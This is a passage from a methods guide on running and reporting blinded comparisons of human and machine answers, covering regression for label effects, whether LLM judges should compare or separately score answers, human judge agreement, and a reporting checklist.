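"Label" is −1 for true labels, 0 for none and +1 for swapped labels, and "order" is +1 if the model's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. The coefficient *b* measures the label effect, and *a* gives the win rate without labels when the two orders are balanced. Clustering the errors by judge treats each judge's verdicts as a group. If many judges saw the same tasks, the analysis should also allow for differences between tasks.

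This method needs a fair number of judges. With ten, the calculated margins of error can be too narrow, and the results for individual judges may be more informative than any statistical model. Adding each judge's guess about the source to the regression doesn't correct for imperfect blinding, because the evaluator assigned the labels at random but not the guesses.

### Should LLM judges compare answers or score them?

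An LLM judge can compare two answers directly or score each one separately, and the choice affects how much style influences the result. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. For pairs of answers to general questions, they had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and told it to leave the facts and any mistakes unchanged.

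Judges switched their preference to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately. Some of these switches could be legitimate, because a more courteous or confident answer may really be better.

A second test makes that explanation less likely. The judges assessed how well answers followed formatting instructions that software could check. When both answers followed all the instructions and differed only in style, the judges called a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but gave the two answers identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. The judges were also told to be objective and to ignore length.

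Judges that gave nearly every answer the same score would be hard to distract but useless. Tripathi and colleagues tested for this by making some answers break one, two or three of the instructions. The two larger judges could usually identify the better answer, whether they compared the answers directly or scored them separately. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate.

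These results matter for human–machine comparisons because chatbots' answers often differ from people's in length, courtesy and confidence, and a direct comparison may let such a difference decide the winner. The evidence comes from four models that are now old, none of them from OpenAI, but other work suggests the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave two sets of answers average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. The models still picked winners when they had to compare the answers directly, and often changed their picks when asked again.

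The methods can also be combined. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges reason about each answer separately before comparing the two. This reduced the judges' preference for wordy and authoritative answers on a test designed to mislead them, and did better than separate scoring on a standard test. With an LLM judge, it is sensible to use separate scores or this combined method, and to treat a direct comparison as weak evidence when the scores are nearly equal.

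Human judges don't show the same clear advantage for scoring. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge pairs of machine-written answers both by comparing them directly and by scoring each one separately. Different students agreed on the better answer 59% of the time in direct comparisons and 54% of the time when preferences were inferred from scores. After correcting for chance, agreement was almost the same (kappa of 0.40 and 0.38). But a student's direct choice matched the preference inferred from their own scores only 60% of the time. The method can therefore change the result even when the judges and answers stay the same, so win rates from direct comparisons and from scores aren't directly comparable.

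### What a report should state

Calling a test "blind" leaves out too much. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a study of 200 trials described as double-blind, whose researchers had blinded 18 different combinations of people. A report on a human–machine comparison should state:

- who judged, what they knew about the sources, and the exact wording of the question and any labels
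- what the evaluator changed in the answers before showing them, and what could still reveal the source
- wins, ties and losses separately, and how the evaluator handled presentation order
- when and how judges guessed the source, with the numbers of right, wrong and undecided guesses
- any correction for recognition, with the uncorrected win rate beside it and the origin of δ
- the numbers of judges, tasks and verdicts per judge, and how the margins of error allow for repeated verdicts
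- for an LLM judge, the model version, the full prompt, and whether it compared answers or scored them separately
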